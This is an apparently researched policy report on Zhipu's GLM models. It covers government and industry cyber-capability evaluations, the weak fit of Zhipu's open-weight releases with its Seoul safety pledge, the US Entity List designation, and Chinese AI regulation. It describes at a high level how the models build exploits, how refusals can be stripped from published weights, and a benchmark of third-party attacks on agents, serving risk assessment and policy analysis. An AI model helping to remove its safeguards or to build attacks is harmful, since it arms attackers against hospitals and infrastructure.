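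AISI concluded from these two results that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were four to seven months behind the frontier. It had measured a gap of six to ten months in 2025. The new estimate applies only to cyber ability, and AISI states that nobody can draw conclusions about other abilities from it.

The gap may also widen again. AISI saw some of its largest jumps ever in April 2026, from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It doesn't claim that open models will match them on the same schedule. But it also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so its figures probably understate their abilities slightly.

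The security firm Irregular found the same weakness in long attacks. In its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model often explored a target or completed an early stage of an attack but failed to finish the attack. It solved none of the problems in two sets of long tasks. Irregular, too, placed the model's general cyber ability close to that of Opus 4.6.

In another test, by the non-profit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. This seems to conflict with CAISI's finding that the model refuses most malicious requests. Both findings could be right if SaferAI's tasks, like CAISI's exploit tasks, did not state a harmful purpose.

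### Does GLM-5.2 match Claude Mythos at finding bugs?

Zhipu's GLM-5.2 probably does not match Mythos on cybersecurity in general, although it may on some narrow tasks. The claim that it matches Mythos spread in June 2026 in versions such as AInauten's *China's Z.ai claims it can match Mythos on cybersecurity*. That headline attributes the claim to Zhipu, but the text beneath attributes it to the technology site The Verge and researchers it cited, and limits it to "some bug-finding and cybersecurity scenarios". CAISI notes that Zhipu published no cyber results for GLM-5.2.

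The evidence at the time came mainly from two software companies, Semgrep and Graphistry. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that they found GLM-5.2 level with leading American models at discovering vulnerabilities and investigating security incidents, though those models may not include Mythos. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) describes the same results more cautiously, as competitive performance on specific tasks.

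CAISI compared GLM-5.2 and Mythos directly, and Mythos scored more than two and a half times as high on ExploitBench. This doesn't quite refute the claim, because ExploitBench gives the model a flaw and tests whether it can build an attack, whereas Semgrep tested whether models could find flaws. A model could be good at finding flaws and bad at exploiting them. But the broader claim that GLM-5.2 matches Mythos at cybersecurity is wrong.

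Graphistry also suspected that Zhipu had trained GLM-5.2 on answers from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 without permission. Zhipu did not respond to Axios's request for comment. If Graphistry is right, a Zhipu model could acquire a dangerous skill that the company did not intend to teach it, which would make testing before release even more important.

### What publishing the weights does to the pledge

A developer has to apply its threshold before publishing a model's weights, because afterwards it cannot recall the model or keep the safeguards in place. CAISI therefore treats its results on refusals as a minimum estimate of how easily people can misuse GLM-5.2.

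A test result means something different once a model's weights are public. Suppose a model can plan a serious attack on a water company but refuses to. While the model runs only on Zhipu's servers, the refusal and the monitoring might keep the risk below the threshold. Once the weights are public, Zhipu should assume that somebody will remove the refusal, and assess the model as if it would comply.

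A model can also become more capable after its release, even if nobody retrains it. According to the GLM-5 report, for example, the model scored 55.3% on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research. With the same weights, its score rose to 62.0% when Zhipu changed how the model handled the record of its earlier searches, and to 75.9% with a more elaborate method.

Outsiders will find similar improvements for hacking too, so a threshold for open weights needs a safety margin. If Zhipu considered a score of 50% on some cyber test intolerable, and better tools typically added ten points within a year, it should not publish the weights of models that score 40% or more.

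Seen this way, the two-week delay of GLM-5.3 was useful but not enough. Any refusals Zhipu added in that time would last only until someone removed them. The security partners could provide a more lasting benefit, because they had a chance to use the model to look for flaws and get them repaired before attackers had it. Two weeks is not long for that, given that AISI describes even the four-to-seven-month gap between closed and open models as a short window for defenders.

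Under the Seoul commitments, the decision to release a model's weights at all should depend on the test results. A fixed two-week delay affects only when the weights come out, so it isn't a threshold either. Zhipu's plan for GLM-5.4 is closer to what the commitments require, because it makes the release of the weights depend on finishing the safety work. But Zhipu has no public framework that defines "finished", so outsiders won't be able to tell whether the model passed or Zhipu decided not to wait any longer.

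### Does openness make AI safer?

According to Business Standard, Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, defended open-source AI in July 2026 by arguing that security comes from broad participation and oversight. On this view, the public is safer when many independent people can examine a model than when a few companies keep their models to themselves.

Critics sometimes understate the case for this. Two governments and several companies tested GLM-5.2 within weeks of its release, and CAISI didn't need anyone's permission. Academic researchers included its predecessor, GLM-5.1, in *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), which tests whether an attack from someone other than the user can make an agent behave unsafely during an ordinary task. AISI also needs access to weights for some of its safety research.

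Defenders also benefit. DeepLearning.AI reported that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models with the strongest hacking skills. A provincial hospital in Kenya might not know how to apply, or might be refused. With GLM-5.2, it could check its software for flaws on its own computers without sending patients' data to a foreign company, and no provider could later change the model or switch it off.

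Using GLM-5.2 to search for flaws in one's own systems would also be cheap. AISI estimated that a long attack on its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with Opus 4.6, and a long search for flaws should cost about the same. This matters because security has often depended on who could afford it.

Attackers get the same discount, however, and flaws in a released model are harder to correct than flaws in ordinary open-source software. When a volunteer finds a hole in an open-source web server, the maintainers' fix protects everyone who updates. If a volunteer finds that GLM-5.2 will build browser attacks, Zhipu can fix the problem in GLM-5.3, but no one can correct the copies of GLM-5.2 that criminals will keep using.

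The oversight of GLM-5.2 also came too late to affect its release. CAISI dated its assessment 8 July, more than three weeks after Zhipu had published the weights. Zhipu could have gained most of the benefit by giving several outside laboratories access in June and publishing in July. Outside testing doesn't require open weights, since AISI and CAISI also test closed models.

Repairs take time even when everyone has the same tool. An attacker needs one flaw in one hospital, while the hospital has to find and fix all its serious flaws, often in equipment whose maker has gone out of business. The argument is weaker still for biological weapons, because no software update can protect people against a new virus.

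After the launch of GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman warned about open-weight models whose cyber skills are at or near the best available, according to DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI sells access to closed models and loses customers to free alternatives, which is a reason to check his argument carefully. The same caution applies to Tang, because Zhipu gains users and fame from openness.

Tang's argument works for models well below any reasonable threshold, which probably include most of those Zhipu has released. Their help to defenders and researchers is likely to outweigh the harm. But the argument can't replace a threshold, because it doesn't show which models would be too dangerous to publish. Unless Tang thinks no model could be that dangerous, he needs a threshold too. The Seoul commitments would still allow him to publish every model below it.

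### GLM-5.2 against the pledge, clause by clause

The public evidence does not clearly show that GLM-5.2 meets any of the Seoul commitments. In the table below, a duty to publish counts as "not met" if no publication is known, and a duty to act counts as "unknown" if Zhipu could have carried it out in private.

| Commitment | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Opening statement: publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Not met | Zhipu confirmed in 2026 that it had not published one |
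| I: assess severe risks before deployment | Unknown | Zhipu reported no such test |
| I: check that safeguards withstand foreseeable misuse | Unknown | CAISI checked after the release |
| II: publish thresholds, with reasons and examples | Not met | No public threshold |
| II: monitor how close the model is to a threshold | Unknown | An earlier survey answer hints at an internal threshold |
| III: explain how it will choose and apply safeguards | Not met | No such explanation for GLM-5.2 |
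| III: apply safeguards | Partly met | The model refuses most openly malicious cyber requests, but not exploit development |
| IV: publish the process for a model that reaches a threshold | Not met | No public process |
| IV: do not deploy a model above the threshold | Unknown | No public threshold to compare it with |
| V: keep improving risk assessment and safeguards | Partly met | More testing for GLM-5.3, two months later |
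| VI: assign responsibility and resources | Partly met | An ethics committee reviews models; its resources are unclear |
| VII: be transparent about all of this | Partly met | Zhipu answered surveys but published no risk results for GLM-5.2 |
| VIII: explain how outsiders take part, if they do | Not met | Zhipu named outside testers only for ability |
| Affirmed practice: red-teaming | Unknown | Zhipu described a red team in 2024, but not for this model |

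Some of these verdicts are debatable. A stricter reader could mark paragraph VII "not met", since Zhipu's survey answers concern the company, not the dangers of this model. A more lenient reader could argue that GLM-5.2 must have had some safety training because it refuses malicious requests. Zhipu has therefore probably done more than it reports, unless the model learned to refuse from other models' answers.

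Zhipu could also argue that the commitments don't apply to GLM-5.2, because they cover only frontier models and three independent evaluators put it months behind the frontier. That reading would exempt GLM-5.2 even if it could shut down a power grid, as long as some American model could do so faster.

All five "not met" verdicts are for missing documents, and a single framework of perhaps 20 pages could have changed all of them. The unknowns are more serious because they include whether Zhipu tested GLM-5.2 for severe risks before releasing its weights, which cannot be undone. Zhipu did at least test GLM-5.3's hacking skills before releasing that model's weights.

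## Why did the United States put Zhipu on the Entity List, and what followed?

The United States put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025, saying the company's AI research was helping to modernise China's military. It published no evidence, and Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. The listing cut Zhipu off from most American goods and technology, but the company's revenue more than doubled that year, and it has since raised billions of dollars.

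### What the US government said, and what it left out

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, announced the listing on 15 January 2025. The rule appeared the next day in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, and took effect immediately. It covers Zhipu's parent company, Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology, and nine related companies in Beijing, Hangzhou, Nanjing, Shanghai and Shenzhen.

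The government explained the listing in one sentence, saying that the ten companies advance China's "military modernization through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". It did not identify the research, the military body that benefited, or any contract or product.

BIS was more specific about other companies that week. The same rule lists an eleventh company for helping to develop lithography, the process that prints circuits onto chips, for China's most advanced chip factories. In a second BIS rule, *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), the government accused the chip designer Sophgo and its affiliates of supplying Chinese public security bodies and posing a risk of diversion to Huawei. According to The Edge Malaysia, a chip found in a Huawei AI system had already been matched to one that Sophgo ordered from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. No similar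 evidence about Zhipu is public.

A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, adds companies to the Entity List by majority vote. It needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a company has acted against American security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. It doesn't have to publish those facts, prove its claim to anyone outside the government, or hear from the company first. The committee may have had good evidence against Zhipu that it couldn't reveal, for instance from an informant, but outsiders can't tell whether the evidence was strong or weak.

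### What a listing forbids and what it allows

The licence requirement comes from the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover most goods, software and technical information of American origin, and some foreign products made with American technology. An exporter needs a licence to ship any such item, even an office printer, if Zhipu is the buyer, an intermediary, the recipient or the final user. BIS reviews applications with a "presumption of denial", which means it normally refuses them.

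According to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025), the usual exemptions from licensing rarely apply to listed companies, and a company that buys American goods for Zhipu to get round the rule is probably breaking the law too.

But BIS controls exports, and many of an AI company's dealings with foreigners don't involve exports to it. Americans may still buy from Zhipu, and banks may transfer money to it unless the payment is connected to an unlawful export. Anyone in the United States may download GLM's open weights, since this sends nothing to Zhipu. BIS does treat every deal with a listed company as a red flag that calls for extra checks, which may deter cautious companies from lawful business.

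| Transaction | Unlisted Chinese AI developer | Zhipu since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Buying Nvidia's most advanced chips | Licence needed | Licence needed, denial presumed |
| Buying a weaker chip that Nvidia may freely sell in China | No licence needed | Licence needed, denial presumed |
| Buying an ordinary American server part | Usually no licence needed | Licence needed, denial presumed |
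| Receiving unpublished technical data that the EAR cover | Depends on the data | Licence needed, denial presumed |
| Selling a subscription to an American | No licence needed | No licence needed, but a red flag |
| Letting Americans download its weights | No licence needed | No licence needed |

None of Zhipu's ten entries carries a "Footnote 4" designation, which extends the licence requirement to additional foreign-made products. Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI* mistakenly reported that Zhipu had received one. The footnote is attached to Sophgo's entries, in the other rule published that day.

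The listing also can do little about the danger the government cited as its reason. It stops American goods from reaching Zhipu, but the Chinese military can still download most of Zhipu's models for free. At best, the listing makes the next model slower or more expensive to build.

### Does Zhipu work for the Chinese state or military?

Zhipu replied within hours in a statement that Geopolitechs published in full. The company strongly opposed the decision and said it would not materially affect its business, because Zhipu had all the core technology for large models. It did not specifically address the military accusation. It promised to keep to "the highest safety standards" and to the principle of transparency. Less than four weeks later, it missed the deadline for publishing its safety framework.

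Zhipu's links to the Chinese state are well documented. It came out of Tsinghua, a state university, and government funds have invested in it. Its customers include public bodies, as the 61-million-yuan contract in Hangzhou shows. Its December 2025 listing prospectus describes a model for city transport that monitors bus passenger numbers and predicts arrival times. Tang Jie, the founder, has said that AI should serve national strategic purposes.

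OpenAI drew attention to these links in a post in June 2025. It wrote that Zhipu's leaders often met Communist Party officials, including Premier Li Qiang, and that the company had received more than US$1.4 billion in state-backed investment. The investment figure is doubtful because, according to its prospectus, Zhipu raised about 8.4 billion yuan (some US$1.2 billion) in all its funding rounds before the listing, including money from Alibaba, Tencent and other private investors. OpenAI may have counted money that officials had announced but Zhipu never received as investment. OpenAI also competes with Zhipu for government customers abroad, so it had an interest in making the company look like an arm of the state.

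The public evidence of military work is much weaker. Neither the Hangzhou contract nor Tang's remark shows that Zhipu has worked for the armed forces. Zhipu has ruled out developing lethal autonomous weapons, but it could keep that promise and still help an army analyse satellite images or plan its supplies.

Better evidence would be a military contract, a joint project with a military laboratory, or staff assigned to adapt GLM for an army unit. A report that Chinese officers use GLM wouldn't be enough, because they could have downloaded it without Zhipu's help or knowledge. The government's phrase "development and integration" might refer to any of these. Zhipu's state links make the accusation plausible, but the public evidence doesn't prove it.

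### Did the listing cut off Zhipu's chips?

The listing probably made little difference to Zhipu's access to Nvidia's best chips, because the United States had restricted their sale to every company in China for more than two years, since October 2022. The two measures are easy to confuse, partly because the listing coincided with a new round of regulations, as TechCentral's *US blacklists Tencent-backed AI start-up* (2025) noted.

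The effect of the listing itself is the difference between what Zhipu and its unlisted Chinese rivals can buy. For example, Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, to comply with the controls on China. In early 2025 it could sell the chip there without a licence, so MiniMax or DeepSeek could order H20s but Zhipu could not. In April the US government began to require a licence for the H20 too, which removed most of that difference until the government relented in the summer. The listing therefore hurts Zhipu most when Washington relaxes its general controls, because its rivals can then buy chips that it cannot.

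Zhipu said in its prospectus that it had not relied on any items covered by the EAR between 2022 and the middle of 2025. This is hard to take literally, because the GLM-130B team trained its model in 2022 on 96 servers with Nvidia A100 chips. Zhipu's lawyers may have defined "rely" or "covered" narrowly. Zhipu also rents much of its computing power, which doesn't require it to import chips.

Zhipu's spending suggests that it could still get computing power after January 2025. The fees it paid for computing to serve customers rose from 8.5 million yuan in the first half of 2024 to 35.8 million in the first half of 2025. The prospectus does not show whose chips supplied this computing, but it lists dependence on outside computing suppliers as one of the company's main risks.

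Zhipu has also moved some of its work to Chinese chips. By September 2026 it was running one model, GLM-5.3-Flash, entirely on them. The listing gave Zhipu a stronger reason to do this than its rivals had, but the general chip controls push all Chinese developers to do the same, so it is impossible to say how much of the move is due to the listing. Running a finished model is easier than training a new one, so GLM-5.3-Flash doesn't show that Zhipu can do without Nvidia altogether.

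### Money and customers abroad

Zhipu's business grew quickly in the year after the listing, at home and abroad.

| Measure | Before the listing | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 312 million yuan (2024) | 724 million yuan (2025) |
| Research and development | 2.20 billion yuan (2024) | 3.18 billion yuan (2025) |
| Revenue outside mainland China from models installed on customers' own systems | 1.5 million yuan (2024) | 18.8 million yuan (first half of 2025) |

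The 2024 figures and the figures for business abroad come from the prospectus, and the 2025 totals come from Knowledge Atlas Technology. Nearly all the 2025 revenue in the last row came from Malaysia and Singapore. Another 0.86 million yuan came from a category that includes the United States. The amounts are small, but they come from the type of product that brought in about 85% of Zhipu's revenue at the time.

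These figures don't prove that the listing was harmless. Demand for AI grew rapidly everywhere, and Zhipu might have grown even faster if it had not been listed. In *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025), MLex expected the listing to damage business confidence, and some foreign companies may have quietly chosen another supplier. Still, Zhipu's foreign sales rose more than tenfold, so it did not lose its access to foreign markets.

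The Entity List designation does not seem to have deterred investors either. When Zhipu went public in January 2026, it sold 37.42 million new shares at HK$116.20 each, according to Caixin Global. Eleven cornerstone investors, who commit to buying shares before an offering opens, took more than HK$2.98 billion of the HK$4.35 billion total, according to Linklaters. Zhipu then raised several times as much in July and again in September.

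American investors could not take part in the January offering for reasons other than the Entity List, which does not restrict buying shares. Zhipu sold the shares under an exemption from American securities law for offerings outside the United States. The prospectus also excludes anyone covered by a separate American rule, in force since January 2025, that restricts investment in Chinese AI companies. That rule would have applied to Zhipu even if BIS had never listed it.

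In the same prospectus, Zhipu's directors predicted that being on the Entity List would not materially affect the business in the near future. They assumed that the United States would not widen its restrictions or list more of the group's companies. That was a big assumption, since the United States had widened its restrictions only three months earlier.

### Further American measures

In March 2025 BIS added 80 organisations from China and elsewhere to the list, partly to keep advanced computing away from the Chinese military (BIS, *Commerce Further Restricts China’s Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities*, 2025). This could affect Zhipu indirectly if any of its suppliers were among them.

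The more important change for Zhipu came on 29 September 2025. Until then, a listing covered only the companies it named, not their subsidiaries. The new "Affiliates Rule" extended the restrictions to any foreign company that listed companies own by 50% or more, as the law firm Cleary Gottlieb explained in *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025). Zhipu has wholly owned subsidiaries in Chengdu, Zhuhai, Singapore and elsewhere that are not among the ten companies BIS named, and the rule immediately restricted all of them.

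The rule was in force for about six weeks before the United States suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025, as part of a trade truce with China. Under BIS guidance from that day, unlisted subsidiaries again count as separate from their listed parents. Unless the United States extended the suspension, the restrictions have applied to Zhipu's subsidiaries again since November 2026.

Zhipu itself was still on the American list on 29 April 2026, according to *Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology Co., Ltd*, a profile on a website that compiles sanctions data. The profile also shows it on a list with the code "tw_shtc", apparently Taiwan's list for strategic high-tech goods. If so, the Taiwanese listing could matter more than the American one for some purposes, since Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. The website calls these entries a sign of "broad international consensus", though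 they come from only two governments.

### Does the listing undermine the Seoul pledge?

The listing and Zhipu's safety pledge concern different dangers, so the pledge could be worthwhile and the listing still be fair. The American government worried that a rival state's army would become stronger. The Seoul commitments are about severe harm from a model, such as help with a biological weapon or a loss of human control.

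Zhipu could keep its Seoul pledge and still help to modernise China's military. For example, it could test every model thoroughly, keep them all below strict thresholds, and sell the Chinese navy a harmless-looking system for scheduling ship repairs. It could also refuse all military work but break the pledge by releasing a model that gives any criminal instructions for shutting down a hospital.

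Military work would not set Zhipu apart from the other signatories, either. In the summer of 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to US$200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, all of which signed in Seoul. The American objection is specifically that Zhipu may be helping China's military.

### Did the listing make safety cooperation less rewarding?

In May 2024 Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments. Less than eight months later it became the first of China's specialist language-model start-ups on the Entity List, while similar start-ups that had not signed stayed off it. A Chinese executive could reasonably have concluded that signing Western safety agreements earns a company no goodwill in Washington.

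In BIS's press release about the listing, *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025), Under Secretary of Commerce Alan Estevez called the Entity List "a powerful tool that can be used to shape behavior". He contrasted the consequences of supporting China's military with "incentives for working with the U.S." but did not mention AI safety. The incentive that day went to three Indian nuclear bodies, which BIS removed from the list to make energy cooperation easier.

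The best evidence against the argument is that MiniMax and 01.ai joined the Seoul commitments on 7 February 2025, 22 days after Zhipu's listing took effect. They may have made the decision before the listing, but they could still have withdrawn. Zhipu also continued to cooperate with American organisations, answering the Future of Life Institute's safety surveys in 2025 and 2026. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai all failed to publish a framework, which is a reason to doubt that the listing caused Zhipu's failure.

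The listing therefore probably reduced the reward for making safety commitments a little, without changing what Chinese companies did. The Seoul commitments never offered protection from export controls, so Zhipu lost at most the hope of it. The larger problem is that better safety practices would not get Zhipu off the list, because the reason for listing it was military. A listed company can ask for removal in writing, but the committee must agree unanimously. The United States has also given up some of its influence, because a company that already expects BIS to refuse every licence has little more to fear from it.

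### Does it stop Americans from testing Zhipu's models?

The listing has not stopped Americans from testing models that Zhipu has already released. Private American companies have tested GLM-5.2, and so has CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, which is part of the same department that listed Zhipu.

Testing before release is harder but more useful. Suppose Zhipu gave an American laboratory early access to its next model, and the laboratory found that it could break into a widely used type of water pump. The laboratory would want to send Zhipu the attack code and explain how to make the model refuse. If the EAR cover that material, sending it privately would require a licence, which BIS would presumably deny. The laboratory could avoid needing a licence by publishing everything, since published research is generally outside the rules, but then criminals would have the attack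 too.

Even when an American laboratory needs no licence to test Zhipu's models, it may not want to pay lawyers to confirm that. There is no public case of an American tester turning Zhipu down for this reason, so the size of the effect is unknown. A British or Singaporean laboratory would have more freedom, as long as it didn't send Zhipu controlled American technology.

BIS could solve most of this without taking Zhipu off the list, because licence policies differ between entries. For India's listed nuclear reactors, BIS considers applications for sensitive items case by case and presumes that it will approve ordinary ones. It could add a similar exception to Zhipu's entry for information that helps to find or repair dangerous abilities in a model. American companies still could not sell Zhipu any chips under this exception. The committee would have to approve the change unanimously.

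## Could something other than the Seoul pledge explain Zhipu's conduct?

Chinese regulation, government pressure and ordinary business reasons could explain nearly everything Zhipu has publicly done about safety since May 2024. Several Chinese companies that never signed the Seoul pledge have behaved in much the same way.

The pledge changed Zhipu's conduct only if the company did something after May 2024 that it would not have done otherwise. Nobody can observe what Zhipu would have done without signing, so the evidence has to be indirect. If a restaurant promises its neighbours that it will turn the music down after eleven, in a city that already fines restaurants for late noise, the neighbours can learn little about the promise from quiet nights, because the fines could also explain them. They would learn more if the restaurant also did something the city didn't require, or if it went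 quiet while restaurants that had promised nothing stayed loud.

A published safety framework would have been good evidence that the pledge influenced Zhipu, because Chinese law doesn't require one, but Zhipu hasn't published it. The conduct left to explain is the tests of harmful answers, the replies to safety surveys and, above all, the delays to GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.4.

### What Chinese law already required

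China's interim rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, nine months before the Seoul summit. They apply to companies that offer AI-generated text, images or other content to the public in mainland China. If a service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of the algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator.

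The rules are mostly about content. For example, a provider has to prevent its model from producing discriminatory material or calls to overthrow the state. The rules set no threshold for a model that could escape human control or help someone make a pathogen.

Zhipu's wish to offer a chatbot in China explains its early safety work well. Any company with that aim has good reason to filter sensitive keywords out of its training data and test its model on Chinese safety questions, as Zhipu did for GLM-4. Zhipu described that work the month after the summit, so it must have done most of it before signing the pledge.

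The rules explain the cyber tests of GLM-5.3 less well. They cover services for the Chinese public, so they give Zhipu little reason to worry about what a criminal abroad could do with downloaded weights.

### What the AIIA commitments added

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed the AIIA commitments in December 2024. According to Singer, these have a lot in common with the Seoul commitments, and some of the wording is identical. Both include promises to red-team models, to be open about their abilities and limits, and to set up internal bodies responsible for safety. When Zhipu red-teams a model, it therefore keeps a promise found in both, and outsiders can't tell which set of commitments prompted the testing.

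The AIIA commitments differ most from the Seoul pledge on when a company should stop work on a model. They call for risk baselines, but Singer describes nothing in them like the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model if its risks can't be kept below set thresholds. They go further than the Seoul pledge on protecting data and critical infrastructure, and they include a line on safety measures for open-source projects.

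A Chinese company has more reason to fear ignoring a promise to the AIIA than ignoring the Seoul commitments. The alliance works under the guidance of China's industry ministry, while no Chinese ministry backs the Seoul commitments. Singer notes that the alliance's recommendations from 2019 and 2020 became the foundation for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so a company that ignores an AIIA promise may later be required by law to keep it.

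Singer also thinks that Seoul directly inspired the AIIA commitments. If he is right, the summit may have influenced companies that never signed its text, so the similarity between DeepSeek's behavior and Zhipu's doesn't show that Seoul had no effect. Comparing the two companies can still help show whether Zhipu's own signature made a difference.

### What the AI Safety Governance Framework asks

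A committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards published the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026. It is a government-backed guide for the whole industry, unlike the safety frameworks promised in Seoul. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls the first version, from September 2024, a governance "toolbox" rather than a new hard law.

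Version 3.0 gives AI agents their own category, with nine risks from an agent's design to its final output, OhmyNews reports. It also adds separate categories for robots and for cyberattacks, including attacks that AI carries out by itself. Under it, companies should test their systems for safety, make AI-generated content traceable, and prepare internal rules and emergency procedures, but there is no deadline or penalty.

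The framework still has some force because the Cyberspace Administration uses its risk categories when it assesses services under the 2023 rules. OhmyNews adds that an agent with permission to operate other programs gets a much stricter review than a system that only writes text. Zhipu is building its business around such agents, so it can't easily treat the framework as optional.

Version 3.0 can't explain the delay of GLM-5.3, because Zhipu launched that model a month earlier, but it may have contributed to the longer checks on GLM-5.4. An earlier version could also have encouraged Zhipu to test more. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) highlighted version 2.0's call for an AI safety assessment system, though it considered the science of such assessments immature in China and elsewhere.

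### Beijing's plans for open models

Chinese officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (8 July 2026). They also discussed tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. American models such as Mythos had added to their concern.

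Tang Jie defended open models that week, and Popa (2026) pointed out in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* that Tang's own government might disagree with him.

The plans turned into a formal proposal on 16 October. Two ministries proposed to require a licence for exporting the core technology of certain models, including their weights. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that a model would need to meet only one of these conditions:

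- its developer used at least 10^26 calculations to train it
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks in the world's top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export

GLM-5.4 meets neither size condition, as far as anyone outside Zhipu can tell. It has about 750 billion parameters, and in October the largest Chinese training runs reached roughly a fifth of the limit, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The ranking condition is harder to predict. ChinaTalk warns that a top-ten place on a single measure, such as usage, might be enough. GLM-5.5 should have about three trillion parameters, so it would be covered whatever its ranking.

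The proposal is milder than the July reports suggested. Technology already public through open-source release would be exempt, and exporters of open-source AI could get licences automatically. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models online without a licence. The ministries want to ban only a few things completely, such as AI that generates malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure.

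Some of the Chinese government's stated aims are close to those of the Seoul pledge. A commerce ministry spokesperson said the government wanted to prevent misuse and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. Government policy could therefore give a Chinese developer a reason to test for almost the same dangers that the Seoul signatories promised to test for.

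The licences were still a proposal when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) described them on 3 December. But companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October. Within a week of that date, a social media account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly (*China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control*, 2026). So Beijing has not stopped open releases, but it now wants to know about them in advance.

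The timing fits both of Zhipu's delays. Zhipu held back the weights of GLM-5.3 about five weeks after the July report on the talks, and those of GLM-5.4 about five weeks after the October proposal. There is no evidence that officials ordered either delay, but sitting through such a meeting could have made Zhipu more careful without an order.

### Could money explain the delays?

Zhipu can also earn more by holding back its weights. A company that wants GLM-5.4 has to pay Zhipu for it, but it can run GLM-5.3 on its own servers, as the financial company Revolut does for 2,000 engineers. Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* suggests that Zhipu now charges for access much as OpenAI and Anthropic do, and officially cites safety as the reason.

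Xataka also reports that Zhipu changed the licence of GLM-5.3, dropping the permissive MIT terms and requiring a security review from any provider with more than US$10 billion in revenue. Because it covers only very large companies, the requirement is poorly suited to stopping criminals, but it would help Zhipu keep some control over the cloud giants that could resell the model. Those companies reach many users, though, so reviewing their safeguards could still do some good.

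Zhipu's delay in opening the GLM-5.4 API counts against a purely commercial motive. Subscribers could use the model at release, but developers had to wait for the paid API, which lets their own programs use it. According to Yicai's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026), Zhipu would open the API only after completing a "安全评估", which means a safety or security assessment. A company that cared only about revenue would have opened the API at once if it had enough computing power, but Zhipu may not have had enough. Xataka reports that GLM-5.4 produces up to 200 tokens a second at quiet times but only 70 to 80 at busy ones.

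The Chinese phrase is also inconclusive, since the 2023 rules use the same term for the assessment they require. Zhipu might just have been finishing its legal paperwork, but that seems less likely because thousands of subscribers were presumably already using the model by then.

The release of the weights should provide better evidence. If Zhipu publishes them soon after its tests, with an account of what it found and changed, safety will be the more believable reason. Money will be a more believable reason than safety if the weights appear only once GLM-5.5 is on sale and few customers would still pay for GLM-5.4.

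### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index lets readers compare Zhipu with Chinese companies that didn't sign in Seoul. The latest edition, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), covers nine developers. The institute chose them mainly for the strength of their models and their continued investment, and made sure to include at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia.

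Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, from risk assessment to information sharing. The indicators include whether a company tests for dangerous abilities, protects whistleblowers or reports serious incidents. The staff used public documents up to 3 June 2026 and sent every company a survey of 35 questions.

Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F, each in the domains they knew best. They could decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the domains to get an overall score, where 4.0 is an A and 0 is an F.

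It has graded three Chinese companies since the first edition:

| Edition | Zhipu | DeepSeek | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | D | Not graded | Not graded |
| July 2025 | F | F | Not graded |
| December 2025 | D | D | D- |
| July 2026 | D- | F | D- |

Zhipu's grades did not improve after it signed the pledge. They are too inconsistent to show a real decline, though, because the indicators and some of the reviewers changed between editions.

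The comparison within the latest edition is more useful. Zhipu scored 0.88 and Alibaba, which didn't sign the Seoul commitments, scored 0.87. That difference is far too small to mean anything, even though one of the 37 indicators is about the commitments themselves and could have given Zhipu some credit just for signing.

| Domain, July 2026 | Zhipu | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F |
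| Current harms | C- | C- | D- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F |
| Existential safety | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- |

Whether a company signed in Seoul is a poor guide to its score in the index. Seven of the nine companies signed, and their scores range from 2.66 for Anthropic to 0.33 for Mistral. Alibaba, which didn't sign, scored higher than both Mistral and xAI.

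Zhipu was the only Chinese company to answer the survey in 2026, when Alibaba and DeepSeek did not reply. It had also answered both 2025 editions. Fortune (2025) reported that five of the eight companies in the December edition took part. The institute calls Zhipu more transparent than its Chinese peers and credits it with some safety research of its own.

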